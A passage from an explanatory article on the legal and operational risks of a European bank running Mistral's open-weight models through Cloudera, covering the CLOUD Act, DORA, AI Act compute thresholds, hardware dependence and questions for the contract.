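| A European company operates Cloudera's software | Depends on Cloudera's access | Unlikely if Cloudera has no login |

In the first arrangement, Cloudera has sold the bank a tool and doesn't store or process anything for it. The bank can easily enter the second arrangement without meaning to. When a server fails, an engineer may send Cloudera a package of log files, which can contain questions that loan officers asked about named borrowers. The bank should remove personal data from these packages before sending them, and open remote access only during repairs.

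Using a European data centre doesn't change the answer in the third arrangement, because the law applies to the company wherever it keeps the data. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee US authorities would never obtain French data held by Microsoft. He added that it had not happened. Encryption helps if only the bank has the keys, but a model can't read encrypted loan files, so whoever operates the service can usually access the text while the model is processing it.

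Under the EU's data-protection regulation, a foreign court's order isn't by itself a valid reason to hand over personal data. A company that receives a US order for such data could therefore break EU law by complying or US law by refusing. The CLOUD Act gives providers a way to challenge orders that conflict with foreign law, but only the law of countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia.

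A bank that buys from a French company may still face US orders, because US courts can claim authority over foreign companies that do enough business in the United States, and Mistral sells there. Large 4 is also available through Microsoft's cloud, and a bank that uses it there gives its questions to a US provider. Mistral promises a European deployment that it operates itself, independently of other digital service providers and under European law. For a bank that worries only about US orders, that may be a better choice than a service Cloudera operates, though the loan files would then go to Mistral.

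### What EU banks have to prove about suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It makes them responsible for risks from their technology suppliers. Stevens named DORA and the CLOUD Act as rules that push organisations to prove they have control instead of just claiming it. Of the two, only DORA requires proof. The CLOUD Act is one of the risks that a bank has to assess.

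DORA requires a bank to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. A bank that hosts Cloudera's software itself must still list that contract, because the official list of service types includes software licences. The contracts must state where the supplier will process data, how the bank gets its data back if the supplier goes bankrupt, and when either side can end the agreement.

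The rules are stricter for services that support a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. An assistant that helps officers find a clause in a contract may not qualify, but a model the bank relies on to monitor thousands of loans for breaches probably does. If a service qualifies, the bank needs a right to inspect the supplier, and a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. The bank must also consider whether it depends too heavily on one company that would be hard to replace.

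DORA also requires a written exit plan for these services, which the bank must test and review. An untested plan often depends on a password or script that only the supplier has. For the loan model, a good test would be to switch off Cloudera's serving software on a spare machine, load the weights into vLLM and run the 400 test cases from before the launch. The bank should time this and check whether the answers change. It should then repeat the cases with another developer's model, in case a flaw in Mistral's model is the reason for leaving.

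If the bank buys Mistral's models through Cloudera, Mistral may be Cloudera's subcontractor, and the bank needs Cloudera to include the bank's inspection rights and notice periods in its contract with Mistral. If the bank signs with each company separately, it has direct rights against both but may have to work out which of them caused a failure. A bank that only downloads the weights has no supplier to hold responsible, so it carries all the risk.

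### When a customised model becomes the bank's responsibility

Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it, has duties that include documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 say that a customer that modifies a model using more than one third of the original training compute also counts as a provider, but only of the modified version.

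Mistral hasn't published the training compute of Large 4, but one can estimate it. Franzen reported roughly two months on 4,000 processors, or about 2.1 × 10^10 processor-seconds. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the speed assumed in the earlier training example, the total is

4,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14 = 8.3 × 10^24 operations

NVIDIA's newest processors can reach 10^15 operations a second in a well-tuned run. At that speed, the total would be 2.1 × 10^25 operations. By the usual formula, the lower figure corresponds to about 28 trillion tokens of training text and the higher one to about 70 trillion. The lower token count is closer to what developers of similar models have reported.

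One third of the lower estimate is 2.8 × 10^24 operations. Training Large 4 on 100 billion tokens takes 2.9 × 10^22, so the bank would have to train on over nine trillion tokens to reach that threshold, some 600 times the text in a million loan files. Fine-tuning on 2,000 credit memos would take far less computing. The AI Act also counts computing used to generate synthetic training data, but that would rarely change whether the bank reaches the threshold.

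The guidelines set a much lower threshold for a customer that can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model. The threshold is then one third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, unless the original model is in the Act's top risk class.

| Customisation | Operations | Share of the lower mark |
|---|---|---|
| Small 4, 2,000 memos of 16,000 tokens | 1.2 × 10^18 | Less than 0.01% |
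| Small 4, 100 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10^21 | 11% |
| Large 4, 100 billion tokens | 2.9 × 10^22 | 88% |
| Medium 3.5, 100 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10^22 | 230% |

The Medium 3.5 run would cross this mark, but it would use far less than one third of the original compute unless Mistral trained that model on fewer than 300 billion tokens, which is implausibly few for its size. The bank can avoid relying on this estimate by asking Mistral for the training compute, or for a written statement of one third of that figure. The Commission can revise its guidelines, so a bank that plans a very large run should check the version in force.

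The top risk class covers models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to it. Estimates for Large 4 fall on both sides of that threshold. The class changes little for most customers, but anyone who crossed the one-third mark on such a model would take on much heavier duties, including assessing and reducing large-scale risks.

Mistral may owe more documentation to a bank that builds on Large 4 than to one that builds on Small 4, which has a freer licence. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model is in the top class. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence isn't open source if some commercial uses need a separate agreement, which appears to exclude Large 4. Maier likewise calls Large 4 open-weight rather than open source in the strict sense.

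The AI Act treats systems that judge whether individual people are creditworthy as high-risk. A bank that builds such a system from a general model becomes its provider and has duties under the Act, even if it never changes the model's weights. Checking a haulage company's debt ratio is a different task because the borrower is a business. But if staff began using the same assistant to decide on personal loans, the bank would need to treat it as high-risk. For most banks, this rule will matter far more than the one about training compute.

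### Updates, processors and people

A bank that holds the weights can keep running the model if the provider withdraws it, as Mistral's Marjorie Janiewicz argued in October. *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, made a similar argument for security teams. Mistral adds that losing access during a cyberattack can be a security risk. The argument is strong and holds even if Mistral goes out of business.

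The software around the model goes out of date faster than the weights do, because people find security flaws in serving programs, databases and processor drivers, and someone has to supply the fixes. The model may need changes too. Mistral acknowledged after the preview that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, and plans to adjust the model's safeguards over the coming months. As Cornelißen notes, customers who run the weights themselves get these changes only if they install a new version.

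The bank depends heavily on NVIDIA for hardware, because Mistral's published requirements and Cloudera's inference service are both designed around its products. This means a European bank running a French model still needs US-designed processors.

The US government can restrict exports of advanced AI processors. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have limited their sale to several EU countries, including Poland and Portugal, but it withdrew the rule in May before companies had to comply. Processors that a bank already owns would keep working under such a rule, but the bank would have difficulty replacing them or adding more.

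A bank could partly reduce its dependence on NVIDIA by keeping a compressed version of Small 4 running on other hardware, as an emergency service for its most urgent questions. Small 4 also runs on vLLM and llama.cpp, open-source programs that support other makers' processors. llama.cpp can even run it on ordinary CPUs, though slowly. Large 4 is much harder to run this way because of its size.

Skilled people may be the scarcest resource. Suppose two engineers know how the bank prepared its training data and why it rejected the first three versions of the model. If one of them joins a technology company after Mistral's visiting scientists have left, the bank may be unable to repeat the work. It would still have the weights, but it couldn't improve them. Its own staff should carry out one complete training run, from the raw files to the test results, before the outside specialists leave.

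### The argument over "sovereign AI"

Cloudera's Wim Stoop told Stevens that sovereign AI is the top of a progression that starts with sovereign data, sovereign cloud and local operations. He sees part of Mistral's appeal as being that a French company provides "the complete stack". But in this partnership, Cloudera, a US company, provides the data platform, and another US company designs the processors.

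That is one good reason to agree with LeMagIT that the alliance is more about private AI than sovereignty. Self-hosting with Cloudera can keep the data private, but sovereignty also means being able to keep operating if a supplier or a foreign government cuts off access. A bank has a good claim to be able to do so with the model, a weaker claim with the data platform and the weakest with the processors.

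Le Recul criticised Mistral for presenting Large 4 as an open-weight model built for sovereignty on 6 October, when nobody could yet download the weights or read the licence. Mistral released both before the end of the month, as it had promised, so this complaint no longer applies. Maier makes a more modest claim for the weights, which is that whoever runs them decides where the data goes. That is a real benefit, and a bank can check it, unlike most claims of sovereignty.

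Mistral's French origin can still be useful, because a European court can enforce a contract against it at home and a US order to stop serving a customer would be less likely to bind it. But these advantages apply only to Mistral's part of the arrangement. A customer who wants them throughout also has to check which countries' courts and orders can bind Cloudera, the hosting company and anyone with a login.

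### Questions for the contract

The bank should get written answers to these questions before it signs:

- Which licence covers each model, and does a contract with Cloudera or NVIDIA replace any of its terms?
- Is the right to use the weights, and every version trained from them, irrevocable? Does it survive a sale of the bank or of Mistral?
- Does any company in the banking group sell access to AI models, and does Mistral agree that the bank's own use is still free?
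- When does the bank receive the trained weights, and in a format that runs without Forge?
- May Mistral or Cloudera reuse the bank's training examples, scoring programs or test results for other customers?
- Who can log in to the system, from which country, and who approves each session?
- What do support files contain, where does Cloudera store them and when does it delete them?
- Will Cloudera tell the bank about a government order for its data, where the law allows, and challenge it if it conflicts with EU law?
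- If the two companies end their partnership, who repairs the integration, and for how long?
- How much notice does each supplier give before it ends support or raises prices, and how long must it keep the service running while the bank moves?
- What was the original model's training compute, and what documentation will Mistral provide under the AI Act?
- Which parts work only on NVIDIA processors, and what has Cloudera tested on others?
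- Can the bank rehearse its exit once a year, with the suppliers' help, and what does that cost?
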